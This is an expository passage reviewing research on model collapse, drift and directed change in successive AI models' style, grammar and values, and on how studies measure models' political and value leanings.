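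Whether models collapse depends on what they train on. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) links collapse to training on synthetic data alone, and Gilestro notes that even in the first study, models degraded only slightly when 10% of the original data was kept. In 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept all the old data and added each model's output to it. Their models did not collapse, although real data fell to a tenth of the pool after ten generations.

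A simple calculation shows why keeping the old data helps. In the earlier example, each model learns from 100 answers, of which 60% are candid at the start. If new answers replace the old ones every time, drift typically moves a lineage by 21 points in twenty generations. Suppose instead that the pool keeps its original 100 answers, and each model copies the pool's proportions and adds another 100. The first model's answers make up half of the enlarged pool, so only half of their sampling error remains. The second model's make up a third, the next a quarter, and so on. The variances add up to

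[p(1 − p)/n] × (1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …),

and the sum in the second brackets never exceeds 0.645. Drift therefore typically moves the candid share by no more than about 4 points in total, however many generations follow.

Accumulation protects less against directed change. If the share of candour in each model's text were half a point higher than in the pool, ten generations would raise the pool's share by five points with replacement and by about one point with accumulation. With accumulation, the total rise is half a point times the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which has no limit, so the share would keep rising, but more and more slowly.

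Training on a growing pool of data also takes more and more computing power. Liu and Han (2026), in *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, cite work by Kazdan and colleagues in which models got worse slowly when each generation trained on a fixed-size sample of the accumulated data.

### Networks that spread probability and networks that concentrate it

Gilestro tested how closely real networks follow the mathematics of drift by training small ones in an artificial world where he knew the true frequency of every item. This let him compare their loss of variants with exact predictions. Two networks that generate sequences gave some probability to items they had never seen, so they lost variants more slowly than drift predicts but also kept producing items that didn't belong. An image network concentrated probability on its most common outputs and lost variants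 faster than drift predicts. Gilestro could reproduce both results by adding one adjustable number to the drift model, which was a rate of mutation toward a prior for the sequence networks and a temperature for the image network.

The image test used thirty kinds of handwritten digits (ten digits in three stroke thicknesses), some of them rare. In each generation, a fresh copy of the network trained only on the previous copy's drawings. After fifteen generations, a separate classifier detected only one kind, a blurred shape. When Gilestro added about 10% real digits in each generation, all thirty kinds survived.

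Drift alone could hardly have done this so quickly. By the standard formula for takeover times, a chain of perfect copiers needs about 2n generations to go from thirty equally common kinds to one, where n is the number of drawings each generation trains on. Fifteen generations would fit a training sample of about eight drawings, and networks like this normally train on far more. The collapse was therefore mostly directed, because the network kept producing more of whatever was already common. The starting frequencies or the network's own biases decided which kind of digit won if repeated runs ended with the same one, and chance decided it if they ended with different ones.

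Gilestro says the image network needed twice as much real data as the drift model, 10% instead of 5%, and he attributes the difference to the network's bias toward common outputs. But his own rule depends on the number of real examples, not their share. The drift model's 5% was ten examples in a sample of about 200, so comparing the percentages isn't very informative unless both training sets were the same size. The two results also use different criteria, since one requires every kind to survive and the other requires keeping 95% of the diversity.

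A network that spreads probability across many items can retain every item in badly wrong proportions, so counting the surviving items overstates how well it has preserved the original distribution. A model that gave the tactful answer once in a thousand times, when the rate in its training data was 40%, would still count as having kept tact. For these networks, Gilestro instead used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which penalises a model wherever the true frequency is high and the model's own is low.

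### Ten generations of grammar

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, retrained two language models with 7 billion parameters, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, over ten generations. In each generation, the current model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers trained the next model on them, starting from the original weights. They ran every condition five times with different random seeds to see whether lineages under the same conditions spread apart.

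Without a filter, the language became simpler. Among 200 test verbs, the share of regular forms rose from 62% to 87%, and LLaMA-2 began to write "wringed" for "wrung". Its active vocabulary fell from 28,412 words to 14,209. Rhetorical questions faded by about the third generation, while simple transitive sentences lasted all ten.

The five lineages converged. They ended within a few points of one another on each of three measures of language, and a measure of the difference between them fell by more than half. Guo and colleagues also started some lineages from artificial text with perfectly regular grammar, and scored how systematically similar meanings go with similar sentence structures. The artificial text began at 0.52 and the natural text at 0.41, but after ten generations the scores were 0.33 and 0.31. Drift would have preserved the difference between the two averages, so the narrower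 gap is good evidence of attraction.

Starting from natural text, the score rose to 0.47 in the third generation before falling to that end point. The formula for linear attraction can't produce such a reversal, and anyone who had stopped after three generations would have predicted the wrong direction.

Guo and colleagues then compared two filters, each of which kept 70% of the passages. One chose passages at random. The other chose them using a larger model's scores for whether a reader could recover the information in a passage, whether the passage contradicted itself, and whether a summary preserved its meaning. The table gives the results for LLaMA-2.

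| Measure | Start | No filter, generation 10 | Random filter, generation 10 | Quality filter, generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic link between meaning and structure | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Accuracy on new combinations of familiar words | 34% | 21% | 23% | 41% |
| Regular forms among test verbs | 62% | 87% | 86% | 71% |
| Variety of sentence types (bits) | – | 3.14 | 3.21 | 4.28 |

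The random filter made almost no difference. Drift theory predicts this, because sampling error is tiny with either 50,000 or 35,000 passages. The quality filter changed where the lineages ended up, and it left more variety than no filter. This need not contradict the theorems in which a fixed reward narrows the output until only the top-scoring variants remain, because this filter discarded only the worst 30% of passages, and unusual constructions apparently appeared in passages that communicated well.

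Guo and colleagues also tried a sample one tenth the size, which should speed up a pull toward the learner's prior about tenfold but not change the effect of a filter or a sampling rule. The lineages settled only about twice as fast, by about generation 15 instead of an estimated 25 to 30. Part of the pull probably came from the way the models generated text. The researchers used a temperature of 0.8 and excluded the least likely tokens, and a lower temperature sped up all the changes.

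The statistics in the paper need some caution because some of the reported figures are inconsistent. Guo and colleagues report an effect size (the difference between two averages divided by the variation between runs) of 4.27 for the rise in the share of regular verbs. But that share rose by 25 points and the five runs ended within four points of one another, which implies an effect size of roughly ten or more. For the rise and fall in systematicity, they report an effect size of 1.87 and a Bayes factor of 247, which would mean that the data fit a real effect 247 times better than no effect. With five runs on each side, the test they describe would give a Bayes factor below ten for an effect of that size.

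They report only their own replication. Mistral-7B gave much the same pattern, and a judge from a different model family preserved systematicity equally well. This makes the direction of the changes fairly credible, but an independent team would have to confirm their size.

### Eight models and one pool

Separate lineages are a simplification, since real models train on one another's text. Liu and Han studied eight open base models of 1 to 3 billion parameters each, from six organisations. In each of five generations, all eight models continued short fragments of human text, and the researchers mixed the results into a pool of 2,100 texts. They then reset each model to its own base weights and trained it on the whole pool.

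Liu and Han tracked the changes with an encoder, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. They averaged the lists for 800 of a model's texts to get its position, then measured the direction from its starting position to its current one. They compared these directions by their cosine, which is 1 when two models' changes point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. When every model supplied an equal share of the pool, the cosine between one model's change and the average change of the other seven averaged 0.97.

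That figure alone doesn't rule out drift, because all eight models learned from the same texts. Suppose 42 of the 2,100 texts involved a conflict between candour and tact, and the models were candid 60% of the time. Sampling alone would typically move the candid share of the pool by 7 or 8 percentage points in one generation and by 16 or 17 in five, and all eight models would drift together.

A second run of the whole population, with different random choices throughout, gives better evidence. The models changed in almost exactly the same direction as in the first run (mean cosine 0.993), whereas two drifting populations would have changed in unrelated directions. The two runs ended only about a tenth as far from each other as from their starting points.

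The models were using fewer function words, such as "the", "of" and "and". The rate fell from 211 per thousand words to 78 in five generations, and to 74 by the tenth in the one run that Liu and Han continued. Sentences increasingly ended in chains of loosely related words. One late text contains the sequence "worthy grateful thankful held adopted possessed required needed necessary".

The fall in function words came mostly from a text-generation setting. To prevent repetition, Liu and Han had lowered the score of any token that a text had already used, and function words are the ones that sentences repeat most. Without these penalties, the same models began at 302 function words per thousand and rose to 339 in four generations, while repeating themselves more and more. Liu and Han ran this version only once, but the trend reversed. The eight models had moved in the same direction because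 they shared a way of generating text, not because language models have a built-in preference for fewer function words.

### Does the biggest supplier pull the others or slow them down?

Liu and Han mainly asked what happens when one model writes most of the pool. They chose Microsoft's Phi-2, whose text was initially the farthest from the others', and had it write 28%, 50% or 90% of the pool. In all four runs where Phi-2 wrote half or more, the other models ended farther from it than they did under equal shares. If Phi-2 had attracted them, they should have ended closer to it as its share grew.

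A model in such a population can differ from its equal-share counterpart because it is behind on the same route or because it has left the route. Suppose two people set out to walk north. After five hours, one has walked 10 km due north, and the other is 4 km north and 2 km east of the start. The nearest point on the first walker's route is the 4 km mark, so the second walker has a delay of 6 km and a departure of 2 km. Liu and Han measured each model's delay and departure in the same way, using a route that joined its positions across five generations under equal shares. They then subtracted the delay and departure of a second equal-share run, because two equal-share runs also differ by chance.

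When Phi-2 wrote 90% of the pool, delay made up 72% of the remaining difference in one run and 64% in the other. These percentages somewhat exaggerate the delay because they are based on squared distances. Squaring the walkers' 6 km and 2 km gives 36 and 4, which raises delay's share from 75% to 90%. Without squaring, delay's shares in the two Phi-2 runs are about 62% and 57%. When Phi-2 wrote half the pool, delay and departure were about equal.

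The next table shows how many generations each population fell behind a second equal-share run and how many function words its models used at the end. Where there are two figures, they come from two runs.

| Who wrote the pool | Generations behind after five | Function words per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All eight models equally | – | 78, 82 |
| Phi-2 28% | 0.1, 0.7 | 78, 80 |
| Phi-2 50% | 0.8, 1.3 | 79, 82 |
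| Phi-2 90% | 2.7, 2.5 | 85, 85 |
| SmolLM2 50% | 0.1, 0.5 | 79, 79 |
| Qwen3-1.7B 50% | slightly ahead in both | 76, 76 |
| One quarter human text, the rest as with Phi-2 at 50% | 1.5 | 100 |
| One half human text, the rest as with Phi-2 at 50% | 2.4 | 119 |

Liu and Han attribute the slowdown to Phi-2's slow pace. When Phi-2 supplied 90% of the pool, it learned mostly from itself and moved less than half as far as it did under equal shares. It therefore kept filling the pool with text from an early point on the route, which held the others back. When Qwen3-1.7B wrote half the pool, it moved about as fast as before, and the others didn't slow down either. The explanation is plausible, though it rests on only three suppliers. The size of the slowdown also depends on the measure. Measured by function words, the population with 90% Phi-2 text was only 1.2 and 0.7 generations behind, while two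 equal-share runs differed from each other by 0.65.

Human text had a much clearer effect on function words. Liu and Han say it slowed the models along the same route, but judging from the figures, it also seems to have moved the end point. With half the pool human, the rate fell to 142 in the second generation, then 129, 122 and 119. It seems to have been levelling off well above the 74 that the equal-share population reached. We would expect this from the theory of reference data, in which a constant supply of outside material stops a directed change at a mixture. A longer run could settle the matter, because a population that was only delayed would eventually reach 74.

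### Did the eight models become more alike?

Whether the models appear to converge depends on the encoder used to measure the distance between them. With DeBERTa-v3, which Liu and Han mainly used, the average distance was 7.7 thousandths at the start and 8.4 after five generations, which shows no convergence. With all-mpnet-base-v2, it fell from 101 to 21, which shows a great deal of convergence. The two encoders' scales aren't comparable.

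Each encoder gives weight to different features of a text. The second was built to put texts with similar meanings close together, so the models may have become more alike in content while keeping small differences of other kinds, though this is only a guess. Both encoders show the models moving in a similar direction, but models can do that without getting closer to one another. A claim that AI models are becoming homogeneous therefore needs to name the feature that was measured. This applies to values too, because a single model's questionnaire answers and behaviour already give conflicting results.

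Liu and Han compare their results with an experiment by Hung Anh Vu and colleagues, whose models did converge when they trained on one another's output. Those models continued from their previous weights for fifteen generations, so the other models' influence could build up. Liu and Han restarted their models, which erased that influence each time. They suspect, but didn't test, that models converge on a dominant supplier only if its influence accumulates.

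Lineages can also exchange weights directly. Developers often merge two models by averaging their weights, and Gilestro tested this with three lineages of a small language model that learned six skills over six generations. When every lineage had to merge in each generation, accuracy fell to 27%, compared with 80% for lineages that never merged. In a separate test, he taught two models opposite conventions for an ambiguous request, such as whether "sort this list" means ascending or descending. The merged model got 2%, 12% and 16% of those requests right in three runs, while the parents got 23–25%. Averaging a candid model with a tactful one may therefore not produce a model that balances the two.

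### From style to values

The large changes in these experiments were mostly directed. Repeated runs moved the same way in Liu and Han's populations and ended close together in Guo and colleagues' lineages, and Gilestro's image network lost variety much faster than sampling could explain. Chance had smaller effects, such as differences in how far populations had moved by a given generation. For example, when Phi-2 wrote half the pool, one run lagged about half a generation more than the other.

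None of these experiments measured values. Liu and Han measured style, Guo and colleagues measured grammar, and Gilestro measured artificial items, images and skills. We can't assume the results apply to values, because the causes of the change were partly specific to what the researchers measured. A penalty on repeated words, for example, has no obvious connection with honesty or kindness. Style also appears in every sentence, whereas only a few texts in a pool may involve a particular moral choice. A population could therefore move steadily in style while its values drifted.

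To find out, researchers would need prompts that call for a choice between values, because fragments of ordinary text rarely do. They would also need several populations with separate pools, since chance events in a shared pool affect all eight models that use it. Even five populations would give only rough answers. If their results typically differed by 5 points, an average shift would have to exceed about 6 points to be distinguishable from chance. Some populations should start mostly candid and others mostly tactful, and the experiment should run well beyond three generations in case the values reverse direction as systematicity did. It should also include a control group that trains only on human text, like the one Proskurina and colleagues used.

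Researchers should also vary the generation settings and the filter, because both changed the end point here. *Technohybridism* (2026) points out that people and institutions select which machine-written text persists in public, and their choices may favour some values over others. Researchers should test restarted and continued training separately too.

Measuring changes in rare values would require far more text than these studies collected. If a model expressed some value in 1% of its answers, the 800 texts that Liu and Han measured per model would contain about eight examples. Finding only four in the next generation would be weak evidence of a decline, because a sample of 800 would contain four or fewer about one time in ten even if the value were still as common.

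## Values in successive deployed models

Companies seldom disclose what they trained a model on, so researchers who study deployed models have to infer the causes of change from the models' answers. Outsiders also can't tell how much a model such as GPT-4 learned from GPT-3.5, so they can't assume that successive releases are successive generations.

### Abortion in three languages

In *Identifying the sources of ideological bias in GPT models through linguistic variation* (2024), Walker and Timoneda had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 complete the phrase "A woman who has an abortion is" in Polish, Swedish and English. They collected 500 completions per language from each model, and coders marked a completion as liberal if it supported abortion. The last column of the table gives GPT-4's odds of a liberal completion divided by GPT-3.5's.

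| Language | Liberal completions, GPT-3.5 | Liberal completions, GPT-4 | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | 43% | 57% | 1.7 |
| Swedish | 53% | 67% | 1.8 |
| English | 49% | 96% | 24 |

Each percentage has a sampling error of about two points, so the two models clearly differ. The percentages for Polish and Swedish both rose by about 13 points, which left a gap of 10 points between them. Walker and Timoneda attribute the gap to the training text, since Swedes support abortion much more widely than Poles do. They found a similar gap on Catalan independence. GPT-3.5 gave a negative completion 31% of the time in Catalan and 61% of the time in Spanish, and the gap persisted in GPT-4.

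They attribute the rise in liberal answers to filters that OpenAI added to GPT-4. They couldn't test this by switching the filters off, and GPT-4 had also learned from newer text, so the explanation is an inference. It does fit the much larger change in English, where they say OpenAI concentrated its filtering. Drift is implausible, because a 47-point rise would be unremarkable under drift only if GPT-4 had learned its answer from about five independent examples.

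Part of the rise may reflect fewer irrelevant completions rather than a change in stance on abortion. The coders counted neutral completions as not liberal, including one about how often such a woman visits a doctor. Suppose a model gives 50% supportive, 25% hostile and 25% irrelevant completions. If its successor stops giving irrelevant ones and support remains twice as common as hostility, the liberal share rises to 67%.

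### Later releases

In the largest recent comparison, *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 106 models 150,000 questions each, based on the World Values Survey, and converted the answers into scores for ten basic values. They report that answers became more concentrated from release to release in the GPT, Qwen and Llama families. But their GPT series starts with GPT-2, which had no instruction tuning, and they found that instruction tuning by itself concentrates a model's answers. The trend may therefore reflect the introduction of tuning, which happens only once. Their figures for the later GPT models show no steady narrowing.

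| Model | Spread of answers | Distance from human average | Highest-scoring values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.099 | 1.08 | Stimulation, self-direction, hedonism |
| GPT-4o | 0.116 | 0.95 | Stimulation, universalism, achievement |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.080 | 1.03 | Stimulation, hedonism, self-direction |
| GPT-5 | 0.150 | 0.97 | Stimulation, hedonism, universalism |

Stimulation, which means novelty and excitement, ranked first every time. All four models were nearly twice as far from the human average as Zhang and colleagues' human baseline of 0.53, and they did not move consistently toward or away from that average. This pattern fits both a model family that has already reached an attractor and one that is drifting slowly.

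*Value Portrait* (2025) compares three versions of GPT-4o and reports minimal differences, with gradual declines in universalism (concern for all people and for nature), benevolence, self-direction and achievement. These declines are weak evidence of a trend, because a value drifting at random would fall in both steps between the three versions a quarter of the time. The four declines also aren't independent evidence, because one change in tuning can lower all four values. Benevolence ranged from 0.53 to 0.79 across the three versions, but the ChatGPT variant of GPT-4o scored 0.40, so a researcher who tested the standard model one year and the ChatGPT variant the next could mistake a difference between products for a change over time.

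Mistral Small changed much more sharply, and *Value Portrait* describes the difference between its versions as dramatic. The September 2024 version scored −0.22 on benevolence and −0.38 on self-direction, far from the usual pattern among models. A new base model or new tuning data could cause such a change. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of this research, also reports trends in values within model families, but these examples don't suggest a common direction.

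### Seven similar models and Grok

Khetan and Khetan (2026), in *PoliticsBench*, compared the politics of different developers' models. They put eight models through 20 role-play scenarios, on subjects such as surveillance cameras and the minimum wage, with increasing pressure to take a side. Three judge models scored the answers on ten traits, and a formula combined these into one score from −100 (most conservative) to 100 (most liberal). Seven models averaged between 25 and 39. The eighth, Grok 4.1 from Elon Musk's xAI, averaged −8, although the paper gives its score as −18 and −23 elsewhere.

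The judges gave a deliberately balanced answer a score of 15.5, so zero isn't neutral on this scale. Relative to that score, the seven models leaned left by 9 to 23 points and Grok leaned right by 23. Khetan and Khetan note that Grok's average doesn't differ reliably from zero, but it is more than three standard errors below the balanced answer's score.

The formula also counts "moral certainty" as conservative and "nuanced pragmatism" as liberal, so a cautious answer scores further left whatever its politics. Recalculating the totals from the published trait scores without these two traits reduces the gap between Grok and the average of the other seven from 40 points to 30. About a quarter of the gap therefore comes from how firmly Grok argues. In the recalculated totals, Grok scores −10 and the others score between 15 and 25.

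"Left-leaning" is still only a rough summary. All eight models supported letting people with extreme views give a talk, and none favoured teaching gender theory in elementary schools. Claude, like Grok, opposed a $25 minimum wage and a halfway house in the neighbourhood.

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that most models favored care and fairness over authority, loyalty and sanctity more than people did. But models from different developers also differed systematically.

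### Do preferences converge as models improve?

*PoliticsBench* covers one moment, so it can't show whether the models became more alike. *Utility Engineering* (2025) offers evidence that they do as they become more capable. The researchers took 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and made 23 models choose between pairs of them. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, meaning a number for how much the model favours it. In their formula, the probability that a model prefers outcome x to outcome y is

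Φ((μ_x − μ_y)/√(σ_x² + σ_y²)).

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is the variance of that utility, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If x's average utility is one unit higher and each variance is 0.5, the model chooses x 84% of the time. More capable models, judged by a standard knowledge test, tended to have more similar utilities. The researchers suggest that overlapping training data is the cause, but they didn't test this.

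Some of the convergence could come from better measurement. If two models have identical preferences but half of the variation in each one's measured utilities is noise, those utilities will correlate at only 0.5. If noise makes up a tenth of the variation, the correlation rises to 0.9 with no change in preferences. *Utility Engineering* reports that more capable models choose more consistently, so their measured utilities should contain less noise. A fair comparison would measure each model twice and correct for the noise. The paper's comparison also ranks models by capability rather than release date, so it doesn't follow any one family over time.

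In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) object to the forced choices used in *Utility Engineering*. When they added an option for indifference, that paper's main findings did not replicate. Forced choices can make a slight shared leaning look like a firm shared preference.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked whether such preferences affect a model's work. They tested seven newer models and again found consistent choices. The fitted utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's essay, translation or other piece of writing won a competition. The model had ranked that outcome either high or low. Judges preferred the writing done for the high-ranked outcome 51% of the time, no better than chance. When the models were simply urged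 to do well, their writing won 77% of comparisons. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test convergence, but their results suggest that models could agree in forced choices without becoming more alike in how hard they work for an outcome.

### The river of time

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 70 models and reports 25 in detail. The models answered 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each. Software rated the similarity of two answers on a scale where 1 means practically the same. Different models' answers to the same request averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly compared it to a river.

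Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that comparing against answers to unrelated requests sets too low a standard, because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and a format. They instead measured pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, near the bottom of the range Jiang and colleagues found between models. Some repetition remains even by this standard. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61% of pairs from the same model scored above 0.8, compared with 20–32% of the different-idea pairs.

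Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 new metaphors from 15 models, and 81% of the metaphors mentioned a river. People have used that metaphor since antiquity, so we would need human answers to know whether the models are unusually uniform. The researchers tried to collect some but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

Less common metaphors still appeared, including time as a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher. Schaeffer and colleagues tried several reworded requests on twelve topics, including one that told the model it was a poet who avoids clichés. The strongest rewordings cut the most common idea's share from 48% to about 34% of classifiable answers. Similarly, a value missing from a model's usual answers may reappear when someone asks differently, so testing one wording isn't enough to show that the value has been lost.

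### Narrower than the people they learned from

Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each answer and found that reward models agreed less with people when people considered the answers about equally good. This may be a cause of narrowing, because repeated selection by such a reward model could favour one of two answers that people like equally.

Researchers usually compare models with surveys of people, because they would need to see the training data to show that outputs are narrower than it. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that when models answered on behalf of different countries, the answers for all the countries clustered near the middle of the scale, unlike the real survey results. Zhang and colleagues found that 11 of 21 selected models had less varied answers than any national group of people. However, about 92% of the gap they measured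 between models and people came from a difference in the average answers rather than in their spread.

Neither comparison shows where the narrowing happened. The people who write most of the web aren't representative of their countries, so the training text may already have been narrower than the surveys.

### Why different companies' models might agree

If shared human text is the main cause, models should already be similar before any tuning, and differences between languages should persist across versions. The persistent gaps between Polish and Swedish and between Catalan and Spanish support this. But human text can't be the whole explanation, because tuning moves models a long way. Zhang and colleagues found that tuning moved Qwen models toward the human average but moved earlier Llama models in a different direction.

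Shared raters or teacher models could pass on habits that no company wanted. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both began an advertisement with "Elevate your iPhone with our", but copywriters have used such phrases for years, so both models could have learned it from human text. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same motto for a self-help page, but models from one company presumably share much of their training. More convincing evidence would be a habit that was rare in human text and appeared in other companies' models only after the release of the model that first showed it.

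Similar company policies should make models agree mostly on the subjects those policies cover and in the languages companies check most carefully. The large shift on abortion in English is consistent with this. Policies that reward caution would also raise *PoliticsBench* scores through the two traits that measure how firmly a model argues. These causes can reinforce one another, for example when a teacher model trained under one company's policy writes training data for another company.

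### When a developer changes the target

A developer can also rewrite the principles it trains a model to follow. Suppose it does so to encourage more candour, and the share of candid answers rises from 60% in one release to 75% in the next. This is directed change, somewhat like guided variation, but the developer chose the direction. An attractor inherent in training would keep moving the model towards candour even if nobody had asked for it.

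In the earlier formula for linear attraction, the attractor x* stays fixed as long as the training conditions do. When a company revises its principles, it moves x*. While the new principles remain in force, they can draw models from many starting points, as an attractor does, but the company can move x* again the next year.

A series of scores is seldom enough to tell which has happened. A fixed attractor produces shrinking steps, as in the earlier series of 60%, 70%, 75% and 77.5%. A company that raises its target by five points for each release produces 60%, 65%, 70% and 75%, which doesn't fit a fixed attractor. But a company could also choose targets that happen to follow the shrinking pattern. If its managers keep changing their minds, the series might be 60%, 71%, 63% and 70%, which looks like drift.

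To separate the two causes, the developer could train two successors from the same weights, one with the old principles and one with the new, and keep the rest of the data the same. The difference between the successors would measure the effect of the revision. Any difference between the predecessor and the successor trained with the old principles would come from the rest of training.

Grok is a partial test of how far designers can move the end point. Khetan and Khetan describe it as tuned for assertive, "anti-woke" answers. Its average score was 38 points to the right of the other seven models' average. That is about a third of the 112 points between the clearly left-wing and clearly right-wing answers they used to check the judges. If xAI started from much the same human text as its competitors, then its design choices moved the result a long way, and shared text doesn't force every model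 into the same political position.

That condition may not hold, because xAI could have used different text from the beginning. Its intentions are also unclear. In its published instructions for Grok's chat assistant, xAI asks for a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" on certain political questions. If xAI was aiming for balance, Grok was about as far to the right of it as the most left-leaning of the other models was to the left. Grok's scores also varied widely between scenarios, with a standard deviation of 31 points compared with 8 for GPT, so the designers didn't shift every answer to the right by the same amount.

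Khetan and Khetan tested only one version of Grok, so their results don't show whether its position is stable. If later versions learned partly from other companies' models and moved back toward the left whenever xAI stopped correcting them, that would be evidence of an underlying pull in that direction.

### The records a real test would need

Each model family has only one history. If five independent families all moved in the same direction, that would be weak evidence against drift, because drift alone would produce such agreement one time in sixteen. Real families share training text and sometimes teacher models, so their agreement would be even weaker evidence.

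Developers could make up for this by repeatedly retraining smaller copies. They would also have to record which models wrote, ranked or filtered each part of the training data, and when the reward models and written principles changed. Keeping the base model alongside the tuned one would let them see which stage changed a value. If developers didn't want to publish these records, independent researchers could check them confidentially.

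The tests must stay the same across model versions. Khan and colleagues found that reversing the answer options, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries. Zhang and colleagues found that asking a model to reason before answering shifted all ten of its value scores. Researchers should therefore test each version both with and without reasoning and, where possible, without the hidden instructions that companies add to their chat products. They should also keep some questions private so that developers can't train on them.

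For a value that appears in about half of a model's answers, detecting a change of two percentage points takes around 5,000 independent answers from each version. This is feasible, since Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos report that a study using their software processed more than 10,000 answers. But old versions have to remain available, because researchers who devise a better test later can't run it on a model that its developer has deleted.
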